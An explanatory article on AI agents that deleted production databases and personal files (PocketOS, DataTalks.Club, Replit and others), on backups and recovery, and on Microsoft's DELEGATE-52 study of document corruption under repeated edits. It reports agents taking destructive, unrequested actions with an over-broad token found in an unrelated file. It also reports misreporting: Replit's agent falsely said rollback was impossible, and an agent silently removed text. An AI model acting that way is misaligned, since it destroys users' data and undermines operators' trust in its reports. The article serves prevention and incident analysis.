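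For that it needed an access token, a string of characters that works as a password for programs. According to Crane, the agent searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web addresses for its services, but Railway accepted it for any operation in the account. The agent then used `curl`, a program that sends web requests, to contact Railway's API, which lets other programs control the service. The request contained the instruction `volumeDelete(volumeId: "3d2c42fb-...")`, in which Crane has shortened the volume's ID.

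The token was valid, so Railway deleted the volume immediately. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds. The volume belonged to the production system, and Railway stored the volume's backups with it, so the backups were deleted too. The most recent backup Crane could still find was three months old.

The instruction contains only the volume's ID, so a reader would have to look up the ID to tell whether the volume is a staging or a production one. Neither Crane nor Railway explains how a production volume's ID came into a staging task. Staging and production may have shared the volume, or the agent may have taken the wrong ID from a list.

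### Thirty hours without the records

Crane alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, on X within ten minutes. Cooper replied that this "1000% shouldn't be possible". More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover anything.

On Saturday morning people arrived to collect their cars, and the rental businesses had no record of who they were. PocketOS restored the three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping his customers reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer customers were missing from the restored database, although the payment company Stripe was still billing them.

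Railway restored the data on Sunday. It did so within 30 minutes of Cooper contacting Crane, Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* for ABC News, so most of the outage passed before anyone at Railway established that the data could be restored.

In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab explains that the company keeps "disaster backups" at another site in case of hardware failure or a natural disaster, whether or not a customer has set up backups. He says the deletion made PocketOS's backups look unavailable in the dashboard, the web page where customers manage their services. He doesn't say which copy Railway used. Crane's claim that the backups were gone was true of those he could see, but Railway had others that weren't visible to him.

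This rescue would not work for every kind of deletion. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, another customer, docrocket-mad, later asked for the same help after losing bookings and financial records to a database command that deletes a whole group of tables. A reply on Railway's forum explained that the PocketOS safeguards covered the deletion of a volume. Here the volume was intact and only its contents were gone, so Railway could do nothing unless the customer had made backups. An agent with a database password could destroy a company's records this way without contacting Railway's API.

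Railway changed the API so that volume deletions through it now wait 48 hours, during which the customer can undo them, according to Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026). Abdelwahab says the company also delays the deletion of the backups. The dashboard already had the 48-hour delay, and eight months before the accident Railway (2025) had announced a way to recover deleted volumes, but the agent's request used an older route that lacked this protection. As of October 2026, Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres* still warned that wiping a volume deletes all its backups, and recommended regularly exporting the database to storage elsewhere.

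ABC News also asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment, but Leib's article includes no reply from either. Leib attributes new guardrails to Cursor, but the blog post the article refers to describes Railway's guardrails.

### How far each cause was necessary

Crane and Railway between them point to the agent's unrequested deletion, the token's broad permissions, the lack of a confirmation step and the storage of backups with the data. One way to weigh these factors is to consider what would have happened to PocketOS without each one.

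The deletion would not have happened that Friday without the agent's action. The agent did not have to delete a volume to finish its task, and it could have stopped and asked. But the danger already existed. As Abdelwahab points out, the API treated the request as it would have treated one from an automated deployment script, so a faulty script with the same token could have done the same damage. Agents do seem prone to confusing live systems with test ones. GPT-5.6's tests on Bruno Lemos's live database are one example, and Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, reports that three months after PocketOS's loss, Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test database.

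The deletion also depended on the token's permissions. Security engineers recommend "least privilege", which means giving each program or token only the permissions its job requires. Crane writes that Railway offered no way to do this and that every token could do everything. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that Railway's process did not make the right choice obvious and that the easiest option gave the token more access than the work required.

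Railway's *Public API* partly supports both of them. An account token works for everything the user can reach, a workspace token for one workspace, and a project token for a single environment, such as staging. If the agent had found a project token for staging, Railway would have refused to delete a production volume. But *Public API* lists no token limited to one kind of operation, such as managing web addresses. If those addresses belonged to the live service, PocketOS would have needed a production token, which could presumably have deleted the production volume too. Choosing the narrowest token available might not have prevented the deletion. Railway now instructs agents to use the narrowest token available and never to write a token into source code.

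Requiring a person to confirm the deletion would probably have prevented it. Someone who had asked for routine staging work would have had good reason to refuse an approval prompt that showed `volumeDelete`. Crane wants a confirmation that an agent cannot complete, such as typing the volume's name or approving the deletion by text message or email. An agent could probably supply the name as easily as it supplied the ID, so a message to a person would be safer. Crane also cites Cursor's documentation, which describes guardrails that can stop destructive commands. He does not say whether he had set Cursor to run commands without asking, so it is hard to tell whether a guardrail failed or was never switched on.

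The 48-hour delay has an advantage over both kinds of confirmation because nobody has to recognise the mistake before the deletion. With the delay, PocketOS would still have gone offline, but Crane noticed within minutes and could have undone the deletion himself.

Storing the backups with the data made the consequences of the deletion worse, though it did not cause the deletion. If a copy from the previous night had been stored elsewhere, PocketOS would have lost perhaps a day of bookings and spent some hours restoring the rest. Instead, it had to operate from records three months out of date until Railway found a newer copy.

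### The agent's written "confession"

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. The agent began its reply by quoting a rule against guessing, with an expletive, and added, "and that's exactly what I did." It said it had guessed that deleting a staging volume would affect only staging, without checking whether the systems shared the volume's ID or reading Railway's documentation. Crane presents this reply as the agent "on the record, in writing".

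The model's explanation may not match the calculation that produced the `curl` command. The model generated both piece by piece from the text in its prompt, which by the time of the explanation included the project's rules, the deletion request and a question from a user who had just lost his database. An apology that goes through the rules one by one is a likely continuation of such a text, even if the deletion had a different cause. For example, the model might never have distinguished the two systems, or it might have misread the production volume's ID as the staging one.

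How much the confession should change anyone's mind depends on how much likelier it is if it is true than if it is false. In terms of odds:

P(guessed | confession) / P(did not guess | confession) = [P(confession | guessed) / P(confession | did not guess)] × [P(guessed) / P(did not guess)]

Suppose, for illustration, that the model would write such a confession 90% of the time if it had guessed and 80% of the time if something else had gone wrong. The first ratio on the right is then 1.125, and a reader who was 50% confident that the agent had guessed would become only 53% confident.

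Some of the agent's statements can be checked against Crane's messages, which show whether he asked for a deletion, and the log of tool calls, which shows whether the agent opened Railway's documentation. One statement looks doubtful even without the logs. The agent said it had broken a rule against destructive commands, but the rule it quoted is about Git commands such as a forced push, and the deletion was a request to Railway's API. The deletion plainly went against the spirit of the rule, but the agent admitted to more than the quoted words cover, which suggests that the model was producing a thorough apology rather than a careful account.

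A similar accident happened in July 2025 to Jason Lemkin, an investor in software companies who was building an application on Replit, an online programming service. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the code, but Replit's agent deleted the production database. The agent told him that a rollback (a return to an earlier saved state) was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin then found that "the rollback did work", as he wrote in a post that LatestLY reproduces. The Stack quotes what appears to be Replit's documentation, which says that a rollback includes database changes.

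According to Tom's Hardware, the same agent also wrote that it had acted because it "panicked instead of thinking". People often write this after their own accidents, so a model trained on their writing can produce the sentence whether or not it describes what happened inside the model.

An investigator trying to learn why PocketOS's agent deleted the volume would do better to start with the complete log, including any reasoning the model wrote before the deletion request. They could then restart the model from the same point many times in a simulation, as OpenAI did with its staff's coding sessions, and change one thing at a time. If adding a line to the prompt that identified the volume as production stopped the deletions, that would be fairly good evidence that the agent had mistaken it for a staging volume.

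### Deletion protection and the loss at DataTalks.Club

Two months before PocketOS lost its data, Claude Code deleted the production system of DataTalks.Club, which runs free courses in data engineering and machine learning. Its founder, Alexey Grigorev, described the accident in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*. He managed his servers with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources according to a written description. Terraform keeps a "state file" listing the resources it manages, and `terraform destroy` deletes everything on that list.

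On the evening of 26 February, Grigorev was working on a second website from a new laptop and had left the state file on his old computer. Without it, Terraform had no record of the existing system and began creating it again. He stopped it and told the agent to remove only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied over an archive containing the old state file, and the agent unpacked it, overwriting the new one. The agent then proposed `terraform destroy` as a simpler way to finish. Grigorev found this logical and let it run. Because the state file now described the live system, the command deleted that system's network, its servers and a database holding two and a half years of students' work.

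The production database was safe until the agent put the missing file back. Fortune (2026) traces the loss to the setup mistake on the new laptop, but the file's absence had led only to unwanted duplicates. As with the junctions in the mirror, the command's effect depended on something not written in it, in this case whether the file was there.

Amazon's cloud service, which hosted the database, had deleted the automatic snapshots along with it. Amazon's support staff found one that Grigorev could not see from his account and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. He had to buy a more expensive support plan to get help quickly.

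Grigorev then switched on deletion protection, both in Terraform and at Amazon. This setting makes a service refuse to delete a resource until someone turns the setting off. It would have stopped `terraform destroy` from removing the database, whatever the state file contained and even if nobody read the command correctly. He acknowledges that a person can still remove the protection with a command. An agent with the same permissions could do that too, perhaps because it treats the protection as one more obstacle to finishing its task. Deletion protection is therefore much stronger when the agent's token follows least privilege and cannot change the setting.

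His other precautions are in case the protection fails. He exports a backup every night to storage that neither the database nor Terraform controls. At first he also set up a nightly test that created a database from the latest automatic backup and ran a query on it, because he had never tried a full restore before he needed one.

### The model or the setup

Crane accuses the agent in his title, but most of his post is about the companies involved. He calls the accident a failure of Cursor, of Railway and of the backup design, and leaves the model's responsibility for a later article. Cooper, whose company built the API, described the agent to ABC News as a "rogue customer AI" whose token had full permissions.

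There is a good case for blaming the model. The agent took a destructive action nobody had requested, using a token meant for something else, to fix a problem on a system where nothing was urgent. Crane had chosen what he considered the best model available and had written safety rules into the project. A human contractor who did the same would still be blamed, even though PocketOS had left the token in a file. Limiting what the agent can reach is also not enough, because an agent that oversteps will do some harm within any limit that leaves it useful.

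Some critics blame the setup because PocketOS left an all-powerful token where the agent could read it. The Daily WTF, a site about programming mistakes, criticises both Railway for issuing such tokens and PocketOS for storing one. In another case of deleted files, a reply in the Cursor forum thread *Your AI assistant completely deleted all my files from my computer* describes the agent as a tool that runs commands at the user's request or under rules the user has configured. Grigorev likewise says he does not blame Claude for his own accident, in a later interview with Rootly, *Hey Claude, where's my database?* He had switched off Claude's permission checks and rejected its advice to keep the second website separate, which would have cost him perhaps $5 to $10 more a month.

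Abdelwahab argues that a person knows what "production" means and an agent often does not. He offers no figures for this, and Grigorev's case doesn't fit this argument well, because Grigorev teaches Terraform, saw the `destroy` command and let it run. The same setup would be risky if people ran the commands themselves, though they have less time to notice a mistake when an agent runs them.

The setup view is the better guide to prevention. Better training can make a model less likely to write `volumeDelete` during a staging task, but nobody can show that the probability is zero, whereas a service that checks permissions rejects every request whose token lacks the necessary one. Cooper makes a similar point in Latent Space's *Railway*, a podcast, where he says that if agents work on production systems without safe ways to copy and test data, a deleted database is "not a matter of if, but when".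 Replit also responded by changing its setup. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollback and a mode in which the agent can only plan, according to Fortune (2025).

That does not make the user responsible for everything in the setup. Crane says he did not know that a token for web addresses could delete volumes, and Railway accepts that its own process obscured this. Grigorev learned only afterwards that Amazon deletes a database's snapshots with the database. Users can also easily underestimate how much an agent can reach. PocketOS had assigned the agent a task on staging, but the agent could also read unrelated files, one of which contained a token for the whole account. Grigorev thinks an agent working in development should have no route to production, though he has not gone that far himself. He moved the second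 website into its own Terraform project but kept both sites in one Amazon account because two accounts seemed too much work for one person.

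## When deleted files could be recovered and when they could not

PocketOS and DataTalks.Club got their data back because their hosting companies had copies that neither customer could see. People who keep documents and photographs on their own computers usually have no hosting company to ask for help, but many use Dropbox or Apple's iCloud, which keep a second copy online. Two people whose files Claude deleted in 2026 recovered them through these services. A Swedish television production company lost a finished season when its backup failed, though it is unclear whether an agent caused that loss.

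### A syllabus and fifteen years of photographs

In November 2026 William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update the page numbers in an old set of lecture notes and went to lunch. He came back to a message saying that Claude had deleted his current syllabus and a year of class notes "by accident". The message, quoted by NDTV, also said that Claude had found one wrong page reference (485 instead of 484) but had not yet corrected it. The task did not require deleting anything, and it is unclear how it led to the deletion.

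Claude asked whether Baude could restore the files from Dropbox or whether it should try, according to IT之家's *教授法学教授尝试利用 Anthropic 更新讲义页码，反被 AI 删除全年课堂笔记*, a Chinese news report. Baude recovered everything, which NDTV credits to Dropbox's version history, a feature that keeps earlier versions of files.

Early in the year, Nick Davidov, a venture capitalist, asked Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general desktop work, to organise his wife's desktop. According to dev.ua's *A man asked Claude Cowork to tidy up his wife's files*, the agent asked for permission to delete what it called "temporary Microsoft Office files", and Davidov agreed. It then deleted a folder holding about 15 years of family photographs.

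In a screenshot quoted by Futurism, the agent wrote that its script had run `rm -rf` on what it had treated as a separate, empty folder. If that is right, `rmdir` would have been safer. It removes only empty folders, so it would have failed and left the photographs in place.

Davidov's first attempts to recover the files failed. NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack* reports that the Trash was empty, because the agent had deleted the folder through the terminal, and that standard recovery tools did not work. Particle.news' *VC Says Anthropic’s Claude Agent Deleted 15 Years of Family Photos* adds that Time Machine, the Mac's backup program, had no copy, and that iCloud had already applied the agent's changes to its online copy.

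Apple's support staff then directed Davidov to an iCloud Drive feature that keeps deleted files for 30 days. Docker, which sells sandboxes for agents, says between 15,000 and 27,000 files were deleted, and Particle.news reports that he used the feature to restore tens of thousands of items. So the recovery seems to have been complete or nearly complete.

### The television season and its failed backup

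On 14 October 2026 the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an AI agent had deleted the finished edit of a season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality competition. The paper's unnamed sources said that the production company, Mastiff, had given the agent access to the server that held the edit. Several hundred days of work were lost, according to *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026), a summary on the news site Omni. The channel, TV4, postponed the premiere from 22 November to 2027.

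TV4 disputes the agent's role. At first it confirmed only a technical breakdown and said it knew nothing about any AI. Its programme director, Mia Lindqvist, then said that no "independently acting" agent was involved, that most production companies now use AI, and that the main problem was Mastiff's backup. Finally, TV4 announced that its investigation had found "the human factor" at Mastiff responsible, not AI. The Insider reports these statements in *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge* and says that Mastiff's chief executive declined to comment.

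Little published evidence supports either version. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* notes that TV4 has kept the details of its investigation private, and there are no reports of what task the agent had on the server. "The human factor" might mean that an employee gave an agent too much access, although "not AI" seems to exclude that. The case is too doubtful to count as an agent's mistake.

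This case is much better evidence about backups, because nobody disputes that the backup failed or that the raw footage survived. The editors can remake the season, but they have to choose and arrange the shots again. Editing programs usually store those choices in a project file that refers to the footage and is far smaller, so a separate copy of the part that took the most labour might have needed little storage.

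It is not publicly known whether Mastiff's backup had stopped running, left out the edit or produced unreadable copies. Such faults can easily go unnoticed until someone tries to restore a file.

### Synchronisation copies deletions too

Synchronisation is not a backup, even though Baude and Davidov recovered their files through Dropbox and iCloud. It keeps a folder the same on all of a user's devices and on the service's computers, so if an agent deletes a file on one device, the service deletes it everywhere, usually within seconds or minutes. A second laptop that was off at the time still has the file, but will normally delete it after reconnecting.

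Davidov's online copy changed along with the original, which a backup would not have done. He got the photographs back because iCloud, separately from synchronisation, also keeps deleted files for a while. According to Apple's *Recover deleted files on iCloud.com*, users can recover files they deleted on any device in the last 30 days, but not files they have permanently removed.

Because of the time limit, users need to notice the loss early. If an agent deletes a folder on 1 March, the user has until about the end of the month to recover it, and many people open their old photographs less than once a month. Baude and Davidov found out quickly because Claude told them, which an agent unaware that it had deleted the wrong folder could not have done.

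Some agents can use a web browser, and one that can log in to the user's account to restore deleted files may also be able to remove them permanently by emptying the list of recently deleted files.

If a file is still there but has the wrong contents, the user needs version history, because keeping deleted files does not help. If an agent alters some figures in a spreadsheet in March and the user notices in June, the history has to go back to before the change. The user also has to find the last correct version and copy in any good changes made since.

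Company servers often use RAID, which people also mistake for a backup. RAID stores data across several disks so that the data survives if one disk breaks. As Tom's Hardware notes in its report on the television season, this does not protect against accidental deletion, because the disks act as one and a deletion applies to all of them.

### Backups within the agent's reach

A backup can still be lost if the agent can delete it, as happened to the backups that Railway stored alongside PocketOS's database. On a personal computer, an agent with all the user's permissions can usually delete files on any drive that is plugged in, including an external backup drive.

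In July 2026, Claude Code deleted files across drives while clearing a cache for the Mythic Society in Bengaluru, India, which documents ancient inscriptions, temples and coins. According to The CyberSec Guru's *Anatomy of a Catastrophe*, a post on a security blog, an empty variable in the agent's command made `rm` target everything at the top of the disk. The agent was working in Windows Subsystem for Linux, which runs Linux inside Windows and presents the Windows drives as ordinary folders, so the deletion also reached the C: and D: drives. A copy of the archive on the second drive would therefore have been at risk too.

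In this case, the agent noticed the mistake while the deletion was still running and tried to stop the command, but an automated safety check blocked it twice because the attempt looked like interference with the user's running programs. The deletion continued for about four minutes, until the project's director shut Linux down by hand. The society lost roughly 15% of its records, including the only known photographs of some sites.

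The society has since spent 15 lakh rupees (about $18,000) on network storage and on tapes kept at another site, which no command can delete while they are on a shelf. The CyberSec Guru recommends keeping three copies of the data on two kinds of storage, with one copy at another site and one either offline or impossible to change. It also recommends testing that the copies restore without errors. Baude's Dropbox folder would not meet this standard, because Dropbox is online and accepts changes, but it was enough to recover from a mistake that someone noticed the same day.

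### Why undelete programs fail on solid-state drives

The Mythic Society also tried Recuva and EaseUS, two programs that recover deleted files. Both programs listed the names of the missing files, but the contents were all zeros.

Undelete programs work best on magnetic hard disks, where a deleted file's contents stay in place until the operating system reuses the space. They look for leftover records of where the file was and copy the contents from that location. People who have just deleted something important should therefore stop using the disk, because any new file might overwrite the old one.

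A solid-state drive cannot write new data directly over old data. It first has to erase a whole block of memory, which is slow. The operating system therefore sends the drive a command called TRIM, which identifies the space left by deleted files so that the drive can erase it in advance, while idle. Many drives start returning zeros for that space as soon as they receive the command, even before they have erased anything. An undelete program gets those zeros too, because it has to read the data through the drive.

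The names survived because Windows keeps them in a table that is still in use, so TRIM does not apply to it. The CyberSec Guru states that the drive had physically erased the contents within the four minutes. The zeros do not prove this, but they were enough to keep the two programs from recovering the contents.

Docker also blames TRIM for the permanent loss in December 2025, when Claude Code ran a command ending in `~/` and deleted most of the files on a user's Mac. Docker says TRIM is on by default on modern Macs, so it may also explain why recovery tools failed for Davidov. But some Linux systems send TRIM commands in a weekly batch, and some external drives never receive them. In those cases, switching the machine off quickly and getting expert help may save some of the files.

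### An error at 15:00 and a copy from midnight

Suppose that Anna's computer copies her project folder to a separate server every midnight, and that the agent has no access to this server. She starts work at 9:00 on Monday. At 15:00 an agent deletes the folder. Her last separate copy is then 15 hours old, but she was asleep or at breakfast for nine of those hours, so she stands to lose up to six hours of work. How much she loses differs from file to file:

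| File | At midnight | Just before 15:00 | After restoring the midnight copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| `interviews.docx` | 80 pages | 80 pages, unchanged | Nothing lost |
| `chapter.docx` | 40 pages | 46 pages | The six new pages lost |
| `survey.csv` | Did not exist | 200 answers | Whole file lost |

Any file that Anna deliberately deleted that morning will also come back, and she will have to delete it again.

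She may be able to recover some of the missing work from other copies. If she emailed `survey.csv` to a colleague at 13:00, she loses only the answers that arrived after that. If the folder was also in Dropbox and Dropbox saved a version of `chapter.docx` at 14:50, she loses ten minutes of writing instead of six pages.

More frequent copies would reduce the loss further. If a mistake is equally likely at any moment, the average age of the latest copy when it happens is half the time between copies, which is 12 hours for nightly copies and half an hour for hourly ones.

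All this assumes that Anna notices in time. If her server keeps only the latest copy and she discovers the loss on Tuesday morning, the midnight backup has already replaced the good copy with a copy of the empty project folder, and she has lost all 80 pages of interviews as well. If the server keeps the last seven nightly copies, Monday's good copy survives until the following Monday's backup replaces it, so she has the rest of the week to notice.

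## How documents decay when models edit them repeatedly

Anna's seven nightly copies would not help her if an agent changed a few answers in `survey.csv` and she found out months later. Such silent corruption is hard to count in ordinary use because people can't report what they haven't noticed. DELEGATE-52, an experiment Microsoft Research published in April 2026, measures it by having models edit documents whose correct contents the researchers already know. On average, the 19 models had lost or damaged 50% of the content after 20 edits, and the best three had lost or damaged about 25%.

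Newer models have replaced the ones tested, and the edits were more drastic than most that people ask for, so the figures are a poor guide to what an agent will do to a particular document today. The experiment is more useful for showing how damage builds up and why a user who checks the first few edits may still miss it.

### Edits paired with their inverses

Checking an edited document normally requires a correct version to compare it with, which somebody has to write for every edit. DELEGATE-52 avoids this by pairing each edit with an instruction that reverses it. A perfect model that carried out both would return the original document, so the result can be checked against the original. The idea comes from machine translation, where researchers translate a sentence into another language and back to see what has changed.

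The benchmark has 310 "work environments", about six for each of 52 fields, including Python programming, accounting, crystallography, music notation and recipes. Each environment contains a real document of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens (1,000 tokens is roughly 750 English words) and usually five to ten pairs of edits. It also contains "distractors", documents on related subjects that the edits don't require.

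In the main experiment each model made ten round trips, or 20 edits, working through the pairs in shuffled order and starting again when they ran out. Every edit took place in a new session. The model received the instruction, the distractors and the document as the previous edit had left it, but not the original, and nobody corrected anything along the way. After each round trip a program calculated

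score after k round trips = similarity(original document, document after 2k edits)

One of the researchers' own examples, which IT Brew's *Microsoft says LLMs degrade documents during long workflows* also describes, uses the accounting ledger of a nonprofit called Hack Club. The first edit splits the ledger into separate files by expense category, and the second merges the files again. Here is a much smaller ledger with invented entries:

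```
1   2 March   Pizza for workshop   meals     84.50
2   5 March   Hall deposit         rent     300.00
3   9 March   Train to Boston      travel    62.00
4  11 March   Fruit and drinks     meals     19.75
```

The split should put entries 1 and 4 in a file for meals, entry 2 in one for rent and entry 3 in one for travel. It also has to record the original order so that the merge can restore it. Suppose the model writes 17.95 instead of 19.75 during the split. The merge works from the split files, so it copies 17.95 into the new ledger, and the next pair of edits starts from that ledger. If a later edit adds up the meals, it will get 102.45 instead of 104.25, and nothing in the document will show that either number is wrong.

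To score the result, the researchers wrote a program for each field that breaks a document into meaningful parts, such as ledger entries or recipe ingredients. A wrong amount should lower the score, but extra spaces don't. They tested each program by deleting parts of a document. If a quarter of the parts were missing, the score had to be 75% or less.

### Why the loss slows down

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, with 96.8% after the first round trip and 80.9% after the tenth. GPT 5.4 fell from 94.3% to 71.5%. Python was the only field in which most of the models preserved documents well enough for the researchers to consider them ready for delegated work. *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, a May 2026 follow-up from Microsoft Research, reports that the strong models lost less than 1% on average in Python.

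For the best models, an average of 25% of a document's content was missing or wrong after all the edits. IT Brew misread this figure when it reported that the models "corrupted data about one-quarter of the time". Gemini's first round trip, which consisted of two edits, preserved 96.8% of the content. If both edits did equal harm, each preserved about 98.4%, the square root of 96.8%.

If every round trip had lost the same share as the first, the scores after ten would have been

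Gemini 3.1 Pro: 0.968¹⁰ ≈ 0.72

GPT 5.4: 0.943¹⁰ ≈ 0.56

Both models did considerably better than this, so the loss must have slowed down. Part of the reason is that the researchers found repeated edits do less harm than new ones, and with five to ten pairs per document, the same pair often comes up twice in ten round trips. In a separate test on one environment per field, GPT 5.4 scored 66.9% after ten round trips with varied edits, but 87.1% when it repeated a single pair ten times. Once a model has put a document through a particular conversion, it can apparently repeat it without changing much more.

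The average can also fall more slowly over time because some documents lose more than others. Suppose that 80% of documents never lose anything and the other 20% lose 16% of their remaining content on every round trip. The average after one round trip is 96.8%, the same as Gemini's, but after ten it is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.84¹⁰, or about 83%. By then the vulnerable documents have only about 17% of their content left to lose, and the rest are still intact.

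The researchers extended the experiment to 100 edits for four OpenAI models by repeating the same pairs. Although the loss had slowed, it did not level off for any of the four, and GPT 5.4 ended at 58.7%.

### A few large errors do most of the damage

In individual runs, a document would come back almost perfect from several round trips and then lose 10 to 30 points or more in one. The averages hide these sudden drops and make the decline look gradual. The researchers called any drop of at least 10 points in a single round trip a critical failure, and these failures account for at least 80% of the total loss in every model.

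Gemini had at least one critical failure in 38% of its runs, and GPT 5.4 in 55%. These failures lowered Gemini's score by an average of 19.2 points across all runs. Since 62% of the runs had none, the others must have lost about 50 points each on average. After 20 edits by Gemini, a document was therefore probably either close to the original or badly damaged, and much less often 19% wrong.

This makes spot checks less reassuring than they seem. GPT 5.4 completed the first round trip without a critical failure in 86% of runs, so most people who carefully checked its first two edits would have found little wrong. Many would then have stopped checking before the first serious error.

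Better models also make errors that are harder to see. To separate missing content from wrong content, the researchers counted the parts of each document before and after, in the 38 fields where such a count made sense:

coverage = parts returned / parts in the original (at most 1)

deletion = 1 − coverage

corruption = coverage − score

Suppose the four-entry ledger comes back with three entries, one of them with a wrong amount, and scores 50%. Its coverage is 75%, so 25 points count as deletion and 25 as corruption. Deletion accounted for 70 to 73% of the loss for weak models such as GPT 4o, but only 22 to 27% for Claude 4.6 Opus and Sonnet, where the rest was content that was present but wrong. The formula somewhat overstates corruption, because when a model drops one entry and invents another, the number of entries stays the same and the dropped one isn't counted as a deletion. But when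 the researchers labelled individual failures by type, deletions were still a minority, at 28 to 43% depending on the model.

A ledger missing a third of its entries looks too short, but changing 19.75 to 17.95 leaves its length and word count the same, and the new figure is still a plausible price for fruit and drinks. Shanti Greene, head of data science at the software company AnswerRocket, told IT Brew that companies should check word counts on documents that aren't supposed to change. This check would catch many of GPT 4o's errors but miss most of Claude's.

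Asking another model to compare the two versions is not much better. The researchers had GPT 5.4 rate how similar pairs of documents were in meaning, and compared its ratings with their own programs' scores. When the two documents were similar in length, the correlation was only 0.47. Models used this way tended to rate damaged documents too highly, because the damaged documents still looked like the originals.

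In *The Hidden Corruption Tax of AI Delegation*, Danjou recommends the automatic checks that programmers already use on each other's work, such as linters, which scan code for likely mistakes. A similar check for a ledger might compare the number of entries and the total before and after the edit. It would catch the wrong price but miss two swapped amounts.

### Larger documents, distractors and tools

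The table shows the percentage of content that four OpenAI models preserved. The first three columns of figures come from the main experiment, which was run without tools and with distractors. For each of the last two columns, the researchers changed one of those conditions.

| Model | 2 edits | 10 edits | 20 edits | 20 edits, with tools | 20 edits, no distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 68.3 | 77.8 |
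| GPT 5.2 | 92.7 | 74.4 | 66.1 | 63.4 | 74.5 |
| GPT 5.1 | 90.8 | 69.9 | 60.5 | 52.1 | 67.0 |
| GPT 4.1 | 88.9 | 62.2 | 49.5 | 40.4 | 52.3 |

Removing irrelevant files from the prompt raised GPT 5.2's score by only 0.7 points after two edits but by 8.4 points after 20, so a short test would have made those files look nearly harmless.

Document size had a larger effect. In a test on five fields without distractors, GPT 5.4 kept 91.4% of a 1,000-token document after 20 edits and 59.9% of a 10,000-token one. The gap was 7 points after two edits. Many contracts and reports are longer than 10,000 tokens, so the short documents in the main experiment probably made the models look more reliable than they would be on such files.

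GPT 5.2's average for a single round trip also varied by type of document, from 97.3% in science and engineering to 89.9% for everyday documents. It did better on repetitive, tightly structured text than on ordinary prose. Edits that split, merged or sorted content into categories were harder than edits to short strings of text, although these effects were small. The ledger example requires both splitting and sorting by category. Images degraded much more than text. Nine image models edited six photographs, and even the best kept only 28 to 30% similarity after 20 edits.

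All four models did worse when the researchers gave them a simple harness with tools to read, write and delete files and to run Python code. The harness should have helped with distractor files, since the models could leave them unopened and mostly did. But the models also processed two to five times as much input with the harness, which may partly explain the worse results.

### The argument over the harness

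The programmer Simon Willison objected to this part of the experiment in the Hacker News thread *LLMs corrupt your documents when you delegate* because the harness's file tools could only read or write a whole file. A model that used them had to reproduce the entire document to change one line. Many coding agents have a tool that replaces a specified passage, so the model doesn't regenerate the rest. Willison thought an experienced engineer could get better results just by improving the harness.

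The models could avoid retyping files by using a Python script to replace one passage or move entries between files. GPT 5.4 used code alone in about 45% of its tasks and wrote out files itself in 49%. GPT 4.1 used code alone in 10%. Willison was therefore right that much of the editing still involved copying out whole files, but in many cases the model chose that method.

A replacement tool would also suit some of these edits better than others. It is ideal for correcting one price in a ledger, but splitting the ledger requires moving every entry, and a script that copies the entries would be safer. The script will still copy an expense to the wrong file if the model puts it in the wrong category.

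Other programmers on Hacker News disagreed about how much replacement tools help. One who builds coding agents doubted that the tools are more accurate than rewriting the whole file, and another replied that harnesses use them mainly for speed and cost. A third complained that Claude Code, which has such tools, still loses comments when it moves part of a function to another file. A fourth had a crude phrase in a project's README, the file that introduces the project to readers. Whenever the agent edited that file for another reason, it removed the phrase, sometimes without reporting it.

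These are anecdotes, but they come from people using the better harnesses that Willison had in mind. Several people also pointed out that most users have never chosen a harness and just paste a document into a chat window and copy the answer back. This resembles the main experiment without tools.

Microsoft Research largely accepted the criticism in its follow-up. It wrote that the harness was simplified and should not be treated as representative of production systems built for particular kinds of work. It added that such systems can reduce the damage by checking their results and using specialised tools. This is plausible, but the follow-up includes no measurements of how much damage remains.

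### How far inverse edits resemble real work

People rarely ask an agent to split a ledger and then merge it again. If the split went well and the merge went badly, a user who wanted only the split would never see the error. The score doesn't show which edit caused an error, because the program checks the document only after both.

Scores can also be too high, because a model that does only half of the first edit has less to undo. The researchers had GPT 5.4 review about 12,400 individual edits, and it judged that the models had attempted nearly 94% of them at least in part. So models very rarely earned a high score by returning the document unchanged. But the 94% includes about 17% of edits that the models attempted only in part, so the published scores are probably a little too high.

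DELEGATE-52 also leaves out much of what people ask for, because it only uses edits that can be reversed. It can't include "make this shorter" or "improve the style", since nobody can recover the original from a shortened report. The edits it does include change most of the document, whereas many real requests concern a paragraph or a cell. Real users may also look at the result and ask for a correction, which none of the simulated users did. The loss should be much lower than 25% for someone who makes small edits and reads each one. The experiment more closely matches the situation of someone who has an agent restructure a long file every week without checking it.

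*Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (2026) tested repeated rewriting without inverse edits. A model rephrased medical notes five times, each time starting from its previous version, and researchers trained other models on the rephrased notes. Models that predicted whether a patient would return to hospital did about as well as before, but models that assigned standard diagnosis codes gradually got worse, because the notes were losing fine clinical detail. The test used a different measure from DELEGATE-52's, but repeated rewriting lost information in both.

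### What the similarity score leaves out

A document that scores 80% may be much more or less than four-fifths usable. If the scoring program treats all entries alike, a wrong amount for the hall deposit lowers the ledger's score no more than a wrong amount for the fruit and drinks. One error may make a tax return or a chemical formula useless, but a person might repair a large loss in minutes if it is a single missing section that still exists in an older copy.

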